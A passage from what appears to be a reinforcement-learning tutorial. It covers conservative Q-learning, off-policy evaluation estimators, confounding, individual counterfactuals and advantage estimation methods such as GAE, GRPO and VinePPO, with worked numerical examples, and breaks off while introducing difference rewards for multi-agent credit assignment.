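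The last term is ordinary Q-learning on the recorded steps. The term with α penalizes high values for actions that the learned policy prefers and rewards high values for actions in the log. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains that the recorded steps anchor the values of recorded actions, so the penalty should mostly lower the values of other actions.

With a table, we can work out the result exactly. The value of an action becomes its target minus α × (p/b − 1), where p is the probability that the policy takes the action and b is the share of recorded choices in which it was taken. Suppose a long log contains accurate results for both bills. With α at 0.2, the conservative values of two simple policies depend on how often the log contains the $10 choice:

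| Share of $10 choices in the log | Value of always taking the $10 | Value of always taking the $5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.80 | 4.80 |
| 10% | 8.20 | 4.98 |
| 1% | −9.80 | 5.00 |

The true values are 10 and 5 in every row. Below a share of about 4 percent, the learner would choose the $5 policy, even though its records correctly show that the other bill pays more. For an action that never appears in the log, the formula divides by zero. The theory excludes this case by assuming that every action has some share of the data.

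Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy will, with high probability, be no higher than its true value. The required α shrinks as the log grows, so a log as long as the one in the example could allow a much smaller penalty. The guarantee covers the policy's average value in a state, not the value of each action. The method can overestimate actions that are common in the log, because the formula adds to their values. In their experiments, conservative Q-learning often achieved two to five times the final return of earlier methods, and it was the only method to beat simple imitation on several sets of human data.

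The harm done by conservative value estimates depends on the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the gap between the conservative value and the true one grows with the difference between the learned policy and the one that produced the log. In its tests on two simulated walking and running robots, conservative Q-learning performed worse as the share of random actions rose in a log that also contained expert actions. Good actions are rarer in a log with more random ones, so a policy that takes them reliably differs more from the recorded behaviour.

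A conservative value therefore combines an estimate of what would happen if the agent took the action with a deduction for how rarely the action appears in the log. The result no longer estimates the outcome, and the size of the deduction can't be worked out from the number alone. The −9.80 in the table is a spurious counterfactual that the designer introduced on purpose. This may be worthwhile for a robot that could wreck a bridge, since missing a better route does less harm than taking one that only seems better. But the value is now too low, and a greedy agent won't correct that error because it avoids the action. If the designer later lets the agent act and learn again, it will need exploration to find out that the $10 bill was worth taking.

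## How can recorded data show what a different policy would have earned?

Offline learning produces a policy that nobody has run. Before using it to treat patients or choose adverts, its designer wants to know what it would earn, but has only a log of what another policy did. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy produced.

### Three estimates from one log

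Suppose a website shows each visitor one of two adverts. Advert A always pays 1 cent and advert B always pays 2. The recorded policy showed A to 80 percent of visitors and B to 20 percent, so it earned 1.2 cents per visitor. A new policy would show A to 20 percent and B to 80 percent, so it would earn 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 cents per visitor. An evaluator who doesn't know what the adverts pay has to work this out from the log.

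*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) analyses three ways to estimate a new policy's reward from recorded data when no decision affects later ones. In the formulas below, x is the state, a is the recorded action and r is the recorded reward. The probabilities of choosing a in x are old(a|x) for the policy that produced the data and new(a|x) for the new policy.

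The direct method trains a model m(x, a) to predict the reward of each action, then averages its predictions over the recorded states:

direct estimate = average of [sum over all actions of new(a|x) × m(x, a)]

A model that has learned the correct payments gives an estimate of 1.8. A model that values B at 1.5 gives 1.4, and the error can't be detected from the estimate alone. Dudík and colleagues point out that the model is usually trained without considering the new policy, so it may be least accurate for the actions that policy prefers. The errors in learned value functions described in the previous section cause the same problem here.

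Importance sampling needs no model of the rewards. It weights each recorded reward by how much more often the new policy would have chosen that action:

importance sampling estimate = average of [new(a|x) / old(a|x)] × r

Each showing of A gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each showing of B gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. For a log of 100 visitors, the estimate is (80 × 0.25 × 1 + 20 × 4 × 2) / 100 = 1.8. The weights must use the correct probabilities for the old policy. A website that picks adverts with its own random numbers can record these probabilities exactly, but a hospital has to estimate how likely its doctors were to make each decision.

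The doubly robust estimator joins the two methods:

doubly robust estimate = average of {[sum over all actions of new(a|x) × m(x, a)] + [new(a|x) / old(a|x)] × (r − m(x, a))}

The first part is the direct estimate, and the second is the model's error on the recorded action, weighted as in importance sampling. If the model values B at 1.5, the direct part is 1.4. Each showing of B then adds a correction of 4 × 0.5 = 2, and since B makes up 20 percent of the log, the average correction is 0.4 and the total is 1.8. If the model is right but the log wrongly gives the old policy's shares as 50/50, the estimate is still correct, because the wrong weights multiply an error of zero.

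| Method | Both parts right | Model values B at 1.5 | Log gives shares as 50/50 | Both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Importance sampling | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Doubly robust | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.56 |

Dudík and colleagues prove that the estimator's bias is the average, over the new policy's choices, of

(1 − true old probability / assumed old probability) × (m − true average reward)

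The product is zero if either factor is zero, so one correct part is enough. When both parts are wrong, the estimate can be worse than the model alone. If the log recorded B's share as 5 percent instead of the true 20 percent, the weight for B would be 16, and the estimate would be 3.0, compared with 1.4 from the faulty model alone.

We can't check an estimate against an ordinary log, because nobody knows what the new policy would have earned. Dudík and colleagues therefore used nine public classification data sets, in which the correct label of every example is known. They kept only the result of one randomly chosen label per example and compared each method's estimate with the answer from the full data. Over 500 repetitions, the direct method was much more biased than the other two, and the doubly robust estimates were less noisy than the importance sampling estimates.

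Recent tests still need a known true value to check estimates against, which is why *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) uses synthetic and partly synthetic benchmarks. In a language-model test in *OTROPE* (2026), the evaluator has to estimate how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers do in comparisons, using data on answers by Llama and Qwen models. The true score, an average preference of 0.843, comes from separate comparisons that include Claude's answers.

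### Noise and long sequences

Importance sampling is right on average, but its estimate from a single log can be far off. If the website's log had only ten visitors, there would be an 11 percent chance that none of them saw B, and the estimate would then be 0.25. If four of them saw B, it would be 3.35, more than either advert ever pays. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which keeps the estimate between 1 and 2. It gives 1.91 for the log in which four visitors saw B. The method is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the log grows. A doubly robust estimate with an accurate model would be 1.8 for every such log, though it would vary somewhat if the payments were random.

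The noise grows much faster when a policy makes several decisions in a row. Suppose the website shows the same person ten adverts and gets paid only at the end. The weight of the whole sequence is the product of the ten ratios, so a sequence of ten Bs has a weight of 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. The new policy would produce this sequence about 11 percent of the time, but the old one produces it about once in ten million. A log of 100,000 sequences will almost certainly not contain it, so the estimate will leave out about a ninth of what the new policy does. If the sequence does turn up, it will outweigh everything else in the log.

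Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, discuss two ways to reduce the damage. When rewards arrive along the way, the evaluator can weight each one only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions can't affect earlier rewards. The variance still easily grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their own method applies the doubly robust correction at every step, working backwards from the end:

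estimate from step t = V(sₜ) + ρₜ × [rₜ + γ × (estimate from step t + 1) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here ρₜ is the ratio for the single decision at step t, Q is the model's action value, and V is the average of Q over the new policy's choices. If the old policy's probabilities are known and the model comes from separate data, the estimate is right on average however poor the model is. A good model reduces the variance, because the ratios then multiply small errors instead of whole returns. But even a perfect Q leaves the noise from random rewards and random changes of state, which the ratios also magnify. Jiang and Li prove that in certain settings no unbiased estimator could have a lower variance, so the evaluator would need more data or further assumptions about the environment to do better.

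### Actions that the old policy never took

All the methods that correct for the old policy need overlap, which means that wherever the new policy gives an action some probability, the old policy must have given it some too. Suppose the website had shown advert A to everyone. Importance sampling would give each record a weight of 0.2 and estimate the new policy's value at 0.2 cents, as if B earned nothing. The weighted version would give 1 cent, as if B earned the same as A. The direct method would use the model's guess about B, made without any data on B, and the doubly robust method would give the same estimate because the log contains no showings of B to correct that guess.

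Comparing two policies needs less overlap than evaluating one. The test design in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) requires the logging policy to sometimes take each action whose probability differs between the two policies. If both policies would show an advert to the same visitors with 10 percent probability, its payments cancel out of the comparison, so the log doesn't need to include it.

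Real logs often have some overlap but not enough. Statisticians measure the shortfall with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the website's log of 100 visitors, this is 100² / 325, or about 31, so the weighted log is about as informative as 31 records with equal weights.

Effective sample sizes were far smaller when Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, tested policies for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on the records of 500 patients. The effective sample size was 1.9 for their proposed policy and 1.0 for a policy learned with a neural version of SARSA, where a single patient had almost all the weight. Lee et al. had also capped the ratio for each step, which changed 47 percent of their policy's ratios.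 They warn against judging their value estimates by the effective sample size, because the estimates come from a fitted model that uses the data differently. The model avoids extreme weights, but it has to generalize to treatments that rarely appear in the records.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, found the same problem in a much larger log. When a policy trained with conservative Q-learning was evaluated on 44,894 patients, the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21 percent, compared with a commonly recommended minimum of 10 percent. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. The method penalizes rarely recorded actions, but this did not keep the policy close enough to the doctors' decisions for importance sampling to work. According to *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, studies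 evaluate such policies inconsistently, and a standard benchmark is urgently needed.

Evaluation is more reliable when the log comes from an experiment with fixed, known action probabilities. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) ranked candidate policies using doubly robust estimates from A/B tests, which assign users to versions at random. It then ran the policies in a simulator with known reward probabilities. Policies that adapted to the user did better than assigning fixed shares of users to each version when users differed in how they responded to the versions, but gave little benefit otherwise.

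### Hidden causes of both action and reward

A confounder can bias these estimates even when overlap is ample. The driver with the traffic bulletin went to the drawbridge on half of all mornings and earned 18 each time. For a policy that always goes there, importance sampling weights each bridge trip by 1/0.5 = 2, so its estimate is 0.5 × 2 × 18 = 18. A reward model trained on the log also predicts 18, so the doubly robust correction is zero. All three methods give 18, but the true value is 9. Both parts of the doubly robust estimator fit the log perfectly, so neither can correct for a factor that the log leaves out.

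The same thing could happen in a hospital if doctors treat patients earlier when they look worse in ways that nobody writes down. *ABC'S of AI*, a commentary for clinicians, discusses a 2025 study by Kalitmouttou et al. of when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, in septic shock. Using the records of more than 14,000 patients, Kalitmouttou et al. projected that following their learned policy would have reduced the odds of death by 19 percent. The commentary explains the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to account for such a result. The E-value here is 1.46, meaning that a factor linked to both treatment and outcome by a risk ratio of 1.46 could explain the effect away. How ill a patient looks could plausibly be linked that strongly to both.

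An experiment can avoid this doubt. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a trial that randomly assigns 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho to start vasopressin when the dose of other drugs reaches either a lower or a higher threshold, and compares deaths within 28 days. The trial tests two simple rules, not the learned policy, but how ill a patient looks cannot affect which rule the hospital follows.

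### When the agent's inclination is evidence

Random assignment removes confounding, but it can also discard useful information. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, illustrate this with a "Greedy Casino". The casino has two slot machines. It has learned that a gambler's choice between them depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking, each of which is true half the time, independently of the other. The machines detect both and set the chance of winning accordingly:

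| Gambler and lights | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 | Machine the gambler prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | 10% | 50% | 1 |
| Sober, blinking | 50% | 10% | 2 |
| Drunk, not blinking | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Drunk, blinking | 20% | 40% | 1 |

Gamblers who follow their preference win 15 percent of the time on either machine. The law requires a win rate of at least 30 percent, so an inspector tests the casino by assigning gamblers to machines at random. These gamblers win exactly 30 percent of the time on each machine, and the casino passes.

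An ordinary learning agent reaches the same result as the inspector. It tries both machines, estimates a value of 0.30 for each, and has no reason to prefer either. Both values are correct as the average result of playing that machine. But a gambler who always plays the machine she doesn't feel like playing wins 45 percent of the time. She doesn't need to know that drunkenness or blinking lights matter, because her preference already reflects them.

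Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose that an agent should pause before acting, note the action it was about to take, and choose the action with the highest expected reward for agents that intended the same action. They call this the regret decision criterion. To apply it, the agent adds its intended action to the state and learns a separate value for each pair of intended and final actions. Recorded data helps despite the confounding, because a log of gamblers who followed their preference shows what following it earns.

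They tested the idea in simulations of 1,000 plays using Thompson sampling, which picks each action with roughly the probability that it is the best one given the results so far. They measured regret, the expected reward lost compared with always choosing the better machine for the hidden conditions. Ordinary Thompson sampling lost about 150, the same as winning 30 percent of plays instead of 45. The version that took its intention into account lost 11, and the version that also started from the gamblers' log lost about 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ordinary method's regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of plays, so more exploration would not help. Bareinboim and colleagues extend the criterion to sequences of decisions in their 2026 introduction.

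Going against one's preference pays only as long as the casino doesn't change the machines. If the casino noticed gamblers doing this and reset the machines, the old log would no longer describe them, and every method in this section would fail for the same reason.

### What would have happened to this patient?

A doctor or a court may want to know whether a patient who died would have lived under another treatment. Like the question about the robot's Tuesday, this concerns a single case, and even a perfect trial may not answer it. Suppose the survival rate is 50% with or without a drug. The trial results would be the same whether the drug does nothing or saves the half who would have died without it and kills the other half. In the first case, a treated patient who died would have died anyway, but in the second she would have lived without the drug.

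Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that the problem remains even when an evaluator knows every transition probability of the environment. In their example, a treatment leads to four possible outcomes with probabilities of 25, 25, 30 and 20 percent, and an alternative gives 0, 25, 25 and 50 percent. A patient received the first treatment and had outcome 2. Oberst and Sontag construct two mechanisms that match all these probabilities. With the alternative treatment, she would have had outcome 3 under one mechanism and outcome 4 under the other.

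To choose between such mechanisms, the evaluator needs an assumption that data cannot test. When there are only two outcomes, a common assumption is monotonicity, which says that a treatment that is better on average never harms anyone. For more outcomes, Oberst and Sontag propose counterfactual stability. It says that a patient's outcome can change to another one only if the alternative treatment multiplies the probability of that other outcome by a larger factor than the probability of the outcome she had. In the example, outcome 2 keeps its probability, outcome 3 becomes less likely and outcome 4 becomes 2.5 times as likely, so she would have had outcome 2 or outcome 4.

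They then build the Gumbel-Max model, which satisfies the condition. It adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each outcome's probability, and the outcome with the highest total occurs. To answer a question about one patient, the evaluator draws random numbers consistent with what happened to her, keeps them fixed, and replaces the outcome probabilities with those for the other treatment. In the example, this gives a 77 percent chance that she would still have had outcome 2 and a 23 percent chance of outcome 4.

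These answers average out to the policy's ordinary value over all patients, whichever matching mechanism the evaluator assumes. The assumption only affects how the gain or loss is divided among the patients. Oberst and Sontag use the individual answers to look for faults in a policy. They simulated 1,000 sepsis patients under a nearly optimal policy, hid two variables, blood glucose and diabetes, and learned a new policy from the remaining data. Weighted importance sampling and a model-based estimate both rated the new policy above the old one, though it was much worse. The counterfactual estimate was just as wrong on average, but it also identified the 10 percent of patients who had died and, according to the estimate, would have lived under the new policy. One such patient's chart showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while her glucose was dangerously low. A doctor could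 spot this from the chart, even though the model had never received the glucose readings.

Another approach is to report a range instead of choosing one mechanism. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) calculates the lowest and highest probability of each outcome over all mechanisms that fit the data. In one small example, the range for each of two possible outcomes is 0 to 1 without further assumptions, so the data give no information about the individual case. The Gumbel-Max model gives the two outcomes probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. Lally and colleagues object that the second outcome was originally only 60 percent likely, and that it should not become more likely because it was possible on the recorded occasion and did not happen. When they rule out such increases and keep counterfactual stability, the probabilities are exactly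 0.4 and 0.6.

The width of the ranges depends mostly on how random the environment is. With both assumptions, the ranges averaged 0.08 wide in a simple navigation task where moves usually succeeded, and 0.55 in a much more random version. Lally and colleagues also computed policies that do as well as possible under the least favourable mechanism. In all five test environments, these policies had a better worst case on average than policies that relied on the Gumbel-Max model.

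Their calculation starts from known transition probabilities, but a hospital would have to estimate them. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) allows for this by starting from a range for each probability. Under the Gumbel-Max model, the result is still exact for the action taken, because the log contains its outcome. For every other action, the result is a lower and an upper bound.

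## How do advantage estimates compare an action with its alternatives?

Off-policy evaluation estimates the return a given policy would get. An agent can also use the returns from its own actions to improve its policy directly. Policy gradient methods use a policy with adjustable weights, usually a neural network, that outputs a probability for each action. After each batch of trials, the algorithm moves the weights in the direction that should raise the expected return. To find that direction, it has to estimate whether an action did better than the alternatives would have, even though the agent took only one action each time.

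### The policy gradient

Suppose the robot at the drawbridge waits with probability p and turns back with probability 1 − p. Waiting has an action value of 10 and turning back has an action value of 2, so the expected return is 10p + 2(1 − p). Its gradient with respect to p is 8, so the robot should wait more often. This calculation uses both action values, which the robot doesn't have, so it has to estimate the gradient from single trials.

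The usual method relies on a fact about logarithms: the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. If J is the expected return, ∇ means the slope with respect to the policy's weights, and π(a) is the probability of action a, then

∇J = sum over actions of Q(a) × ∇π(a) = sum over actions of π(a) × Q(a) × ∇log π(a)

The last expression is an average over actions drawn from the policy, so the agent can estimate it by acting, recording the return and multiplying it by ∇log π(a).

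With p at 0.5, the slope of the logarithm is +2 for waiting and −2 for turning back. The robot waits and earns 20 on a quarter of mornings, for an estimate of 40. It waits and earns nothing on another quarter, for an estimate of 0. It turns back and earns 2 on the remaining half, for an estimate of −4. The weighted average is 10 + 0 − 2 = 8, the correct slope.

For a sequence of decisions, the probability of everything that happens is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't contain the policy's weights, so their slopes are zero and only the policy's terms remain:

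∇J = average of [sum over steps t of ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) × Gₜ]

Here Gₜ is the sum of rewards from step t on, since an action can't affect earlier rewards. The agent doesn't need to know the environment's probabilities, but they must stay fixed as the policy's weights change. If the environment reacted to the policy, the formula would omit the effect of the weights on those probabilities.

### Subtracting a baseline

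The single-trial estimates of 40, 0 and −4 are right on average but vary widely. They also reinforce the wrong action at times. Turning back earns 2, and because 2 is positive, the update makes turning back more likely. A baseline, which is a number b(s) that the algorithm subtracts from the return, reduces both problems. It doesn't change the average, because

sum over actions of π(a|s) × b(s) × ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) × sum over actions of ∇π(a|s) = b(s) × ∇1 = 0

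The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof fails if the baseline depends on the action, because the baseline could not then be factored out of the sum over actions. If the baseline were the return itself, for example, every difference would be zero and the agent would learn nothing.

With a baseline of 6, which is the value of being at the bridge, the three estimates become 28, −12 and +8. They still average 8, but their variance falls from 344 to 200. Turning back earns 4 less than the baseline, so the update now makes it less likely.

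The return minus the state value is an estimate of the advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that weighting each step by its true advantage gives the policy gradient estimate almost the lowest possible variance. They describe the advantage as a measure of whether an action is better or worse than the policy's default behaviour. The state value averages over every action the policy might have taken, including the one it took, so the agent needs no separate value for any alternative.

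The advantage therefore changes with the policy. If the robot waits on half of mornings, waiting has an advantage of 4. If it waits on 99 percent of mornings, the state value is 9.92 and the advantage of waiting is only 0.08, although waiting still earns 8 more than turning back.

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that this estimator gives a direct learning signal only for the action the agent took. The probabilities of the other actions change because all the probabilities must sum to 1. When the robot waits in vain, the update raises the probability of turning back without any evidence about what turning back would have earned that morning.

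### How far to trust the value estimate

The agent doesn't know the true state value, so it usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state. After a step, it can compare the critic's prediction with the reward it received plus the prediction for the next state:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If V is exact, δₜ is right on average as an estimate of the advantage. Otherwise it inherits the critic's errors. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues analysed, adds the differences from later steps with shrinking weights:

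advantage estimate at step t = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The mixing parameter λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the estimate is just δₜ. At λ = 1, the later predictions cancel, and the estimate is the actual return minus V(sₜ).

Suppose an agent takes three steps and gets a reward of 10 at the end, with a discount factor of 1. The critic predicts a return of 5 at the start, 7 after the first step and 4 after the second.

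| Step | Critic's prediction before the step | Reward | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 7 − 5 = +2 | 10 − 5 = +5 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 4 − 7 = −3 | 10 − 7 = +3 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 − 4 = +6 | 10 − 4 = +6 |

The two settings give the second action advantage estimates of opposite sign. At λ = 0, the estimate is −3, the fall in the critic's prediction from 7 to 4. At λ = 1, it is +3, because the final reward exceeded the prediction of 7 by that amount. If the prediction of 4 was accurate, the second action was bad and the third was either good or lucky. If the critic was wrong about that state, the −3 comes only from its error. At λ = 0.5, the estimate is −3 + 0.5 × 6 = 0.

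With λ = 1, the critic's prediction serves only as a baseline, so the gradient is right on average however poor the critic is, but it is noisy because it includes the randomness of every later step. Lower settings reduce the noise but add bias when the critic is wrong. In experiments with simulated walking robots and a balancing task, Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results with λ between 0.9 and 0.99, while λ = 0 performed poorly because of its bias. They also updated the policy before the critic in each round, because if the critic were first trained to fit the latest results perfectly, every δ would be zero and the policy would not change.

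### Comparing an answer with other answers to the same prompt

Developers use the same gradient to train language models to reason. For example, the model writes an answer to a mathematics problem and gets a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that limits how far each update moves the policy, a critic predicts the chance of success from each partial answer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that the critic is typically as large as the language model itself.

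*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and their average reward is the baseline. If three of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.375, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.484, which gives +1.29 and −0.77. After this training, the DeepSeekMath model scored 4.2 to 6.4 percentage points higher on four tests. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on applying such models to mobile networks, calls GRPO the de facto choice for training models to reason.

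If the eight answers are all wrong or all right, every advantage is zero, and the group contains no comparison to learn from.

GRPO's baseline also violates the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action, because the average includes each answer's own reward. The leave-one-out method, RLOO, compares each answer only with the others. With three correct answers out of eight, a correct answer gets 1 − 2/7 = +0.714 and a wrong one gets 0 − 3/7 = −0.429. GRPO's unscaled advantages are exactly seven eighths of these, so including an answer's own reward only makes the update smaller. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it changes how much weight different prompts get. For example, a lone correct answer among eight has an advantage of 0.875 before the division and 2.65 after it.

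Both methods usually give every token of an answer the same advantage, as *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) explains for GRPO. If a correct answer contains a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour along with the step that solved the problem.

### Restarting from the middle of an answer

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimates the advantage of each step in an answer. Since the state is the text so far, the model can restart from any partial answer and write several new endings. The share of correct endings is an estimate of that state's value. Suppose three of nine endings are correct when the model restarts just before a step, and eight of nine when it restarts just after. The advantage of the step is then 8/9 − 3/9 ≈ 0.56, and every token in the step gets that advantage. The extra endings are used only to estimate values, and the model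 doesn't train on them.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both sets of problems. Writing the extra endings made each round of training up to five times slower than PPO for the smaller model and twice as slow for the larger, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time PPO took with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger.

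The VinePPO paper tested PPO's critic against a reference value, computed by averaging the returns from 256 new completions of each partial answer. For the larger model on competition problems, the share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the reference started low and rose to 65 percent during training, compared with 70 to 90 percent for VinePPO's estimates. Given five possible next steps, the critic picked the best one about as often as chance for most of training. It still looked well trained by the standard measure of fit, explaining 70 to 90 percent of the variation in returns. This is likely because a critic can explain much of the variation by recognizing which problems are easy. That doesn't help it choose between two steps in the same solution, which is what the advantage is for.

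The critic's errors grew towards the end of the solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data while later steps are more varied, so the critic has to generalize further. The sampled estimates became more accurate towards the end because the model's completions from there varied less.

Later papers give similar reasons for avoiding critics. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) describes the learned critic as a known source of instability and bias, and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calls its training notoriously unstable and resource-intensive. But the second paper also criticizes GRPO's baseline as noisy because the group is small. With eight answers and a true success rate of 37.5 percent, the group average is typically off by about 17 percentage points. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that developers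 often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than other methods because the advantage depends entirely on comparing each answer with the rest of its group.

The VinePPO results come from mathematics problems and fairly small models, so they don't show that critics are always worse. Sampling alternatives also requires returning to an earlier state, which a robot can't do after wrecking a bridge. A language model can't do it after sending an email, because feeding the earlier text back to the model doesn't unsend the email.

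Even when a run can be restarted from a state, each new continuation involves new random choices. The continuations therefore show what tends to happen from that state, not what would have happened with the same random choices as the original run.

### Would the reward have come anyway?

A good return can come from a good action or from luck. Mesnard and colleagues give the example of Alice, who plays football badly with children she has just met, but whose team wins because her partner Megan is an excellent player. Alice expected an even chance of winning, so with an ordinary baseline, her mistakes get credit for the win. Once she knows how good Megan is, she can raise the baseline to nearly the value of a win, so her own play gets little credit.

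The robot could do the same if it learned every evening whether the bridge had come down, whichever action it took. If it waits with probability 1/2, its average return is 11 on mornings when the bridge comes down and 1 on other mornings. With these averages as baselines, the four possible estimates are 18, 18, −2 and −2. They still average 8, and the variance falls from 200 to 100.

Mesnard and colleagues prove that such a hindsight baseline keeps the advantage estimate's average correct and never increases its variance, provided that the information is independent of the action, given the state. If the robot could see the bridge come down only by waiting, that information would reveal its action, and the baseline would count part of the effect of waiting as luck. Other information can also meet the independence condition, such as the choices that teammates make at the same moment.

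Their method trains a network to extract useful information from the whole episode. A second network predicts the agent's action from that information, and training penalizes the first network if the prediction improves on what the policy alone would give. In one test, the agent had to pick up a key in one room, gather ten apples in another, and then use the key to open a door for a reward of 1. Each apple was worth either 1 or 10, drawn at random for each episode, so the key made little difference to the total. Standard training with a critic needed about three billion steps to open the door 80 percent of the time, while the new method learned to do so quickly and consistently. But in a simpler task with almost no randomness, it did worse than the ordinary policy gradient. The extracted information wasn't perfectly independent of the action, so the method attributed part of the agent's success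 to chance.

Mesnard and colleagues show that, under a further assumption about the causal structure, action values based on this extracted information are counterfactuals in Pearl's sense, unlike ordinary action values. These counterfactuals take into account only what that information reveals about the episode.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, work backwards from an outcome instead. They train a network to estimate h, the probability that the agent had taken a particular action, given the state it later reached. The value of an action is then

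Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average of [sum over later steps k of γᵏ × h(a|s, sₖ)/π(a|s) × rₖ]

Suppose an agent picks up the key half the time and always opens the door when it has it. If the door is open, the agent must have taken the key, so the probability h that it took the key, given the open door, is 1. The policy's probability of taking the key is 0.5, so the ratio of h to that probability is 2. The ratio for leaving the key is 0. A single episode therefore provides evidence about both actions, whereas the ordinary estimator gives a direct signal only for the action the agent took.

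Picking up the key doesn't affect how many apples the agent gathers, so the method's ratio for apple rewards should be 1. But if the state shows whether the agent is carrying the key, the network can infer which action the agent took, and the ratio becomes 2 or 0. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023), call this a spurious contribution. They prove that a slightly simplified form of the method reduces to the plain policy gradient without a baseline when every sequence of actions leads to a different state. This applies to text generation, where each partial answer contains every token generated so far.

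Their own method, COCOA, conditions on the reward, or on the object that provided it, and calculates

contribution of a = (probability of the reward after a) / (probability of the reward under the policy) − 1

For the door, this is 1/0.5 − 1 = +1 for taking the key and −1 for leaving it. For an apple it is 0, because the agent would have got the apple anyway. In Meulemans and colleagues' version of the key task, COCOA kept performing well as the distance between key and door grew, while the earlier hindsight method and the standard methods got worse. They designed these tasks to test long-delayed rewards, and used small sets of actions so that they could add up every action's contribution. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so COCOA would have to sample them.

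### Actions that the policy almost never takes

The hindsight formula divides by the probability of the action, so Harutyunyan and colleagues require that probability to be above zero. If it is tiny, the formula still holds, but the network that estimates h has almost no examples of the action to learn from. GRPO and VinePPO also have few examples of unlikely actions, because they draw their alternatives from the policy they are training. If a model would find a better method for a problem once in a thousand answers, a group of eight answers will include it less than 1 percent of the time.

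Knowing the exact advantage wouldn't help much either. Most policy networks give each action a score and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The slope of the expected return with respect to an action's score is then the action's probability times its advantage. If an agent takes the $10 bill half the time, the slope for that bill is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. If it takes the bill once in a thousand turns, the slope is 0.001 × 4.995 ≈ 0.005, about 250 times smaller, although the bill is still worth $5 more than the other.

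In most groups of eight turns, this second agent takes the $5 bill every time. All eight rewards equal their average, so every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change.

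## How is one agent's contribution to a team's result measured?

When several agents share one reward, each agent's return also depends on what the others did, so a bad player can win because of good teammates. Working out what each agent contributed is called the multi-agent credit assignment problem.

The simplest approach is to give every agent the team's score as its own reward. Suppose each of 100 agents tosses a coin to decide whether to do a job worth 1 point or stay idle. One agent's choice changes the score by 1, but the other 99 choices make it vary with a standard deviation of about 5. The agent would need about 400 rounds for the 1-point gap between its average scores when working and when idle to be twice the standard error. Wolpert and Tumer call this a signal-to-noise problem in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, and it gets worse as the team grows.

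### Subtracting what the team would have scored anyway

Wolpert and Tumer's solution is the difference reward:

difference reward of agent i = team's score − team's score with agent i's action replaced by a default

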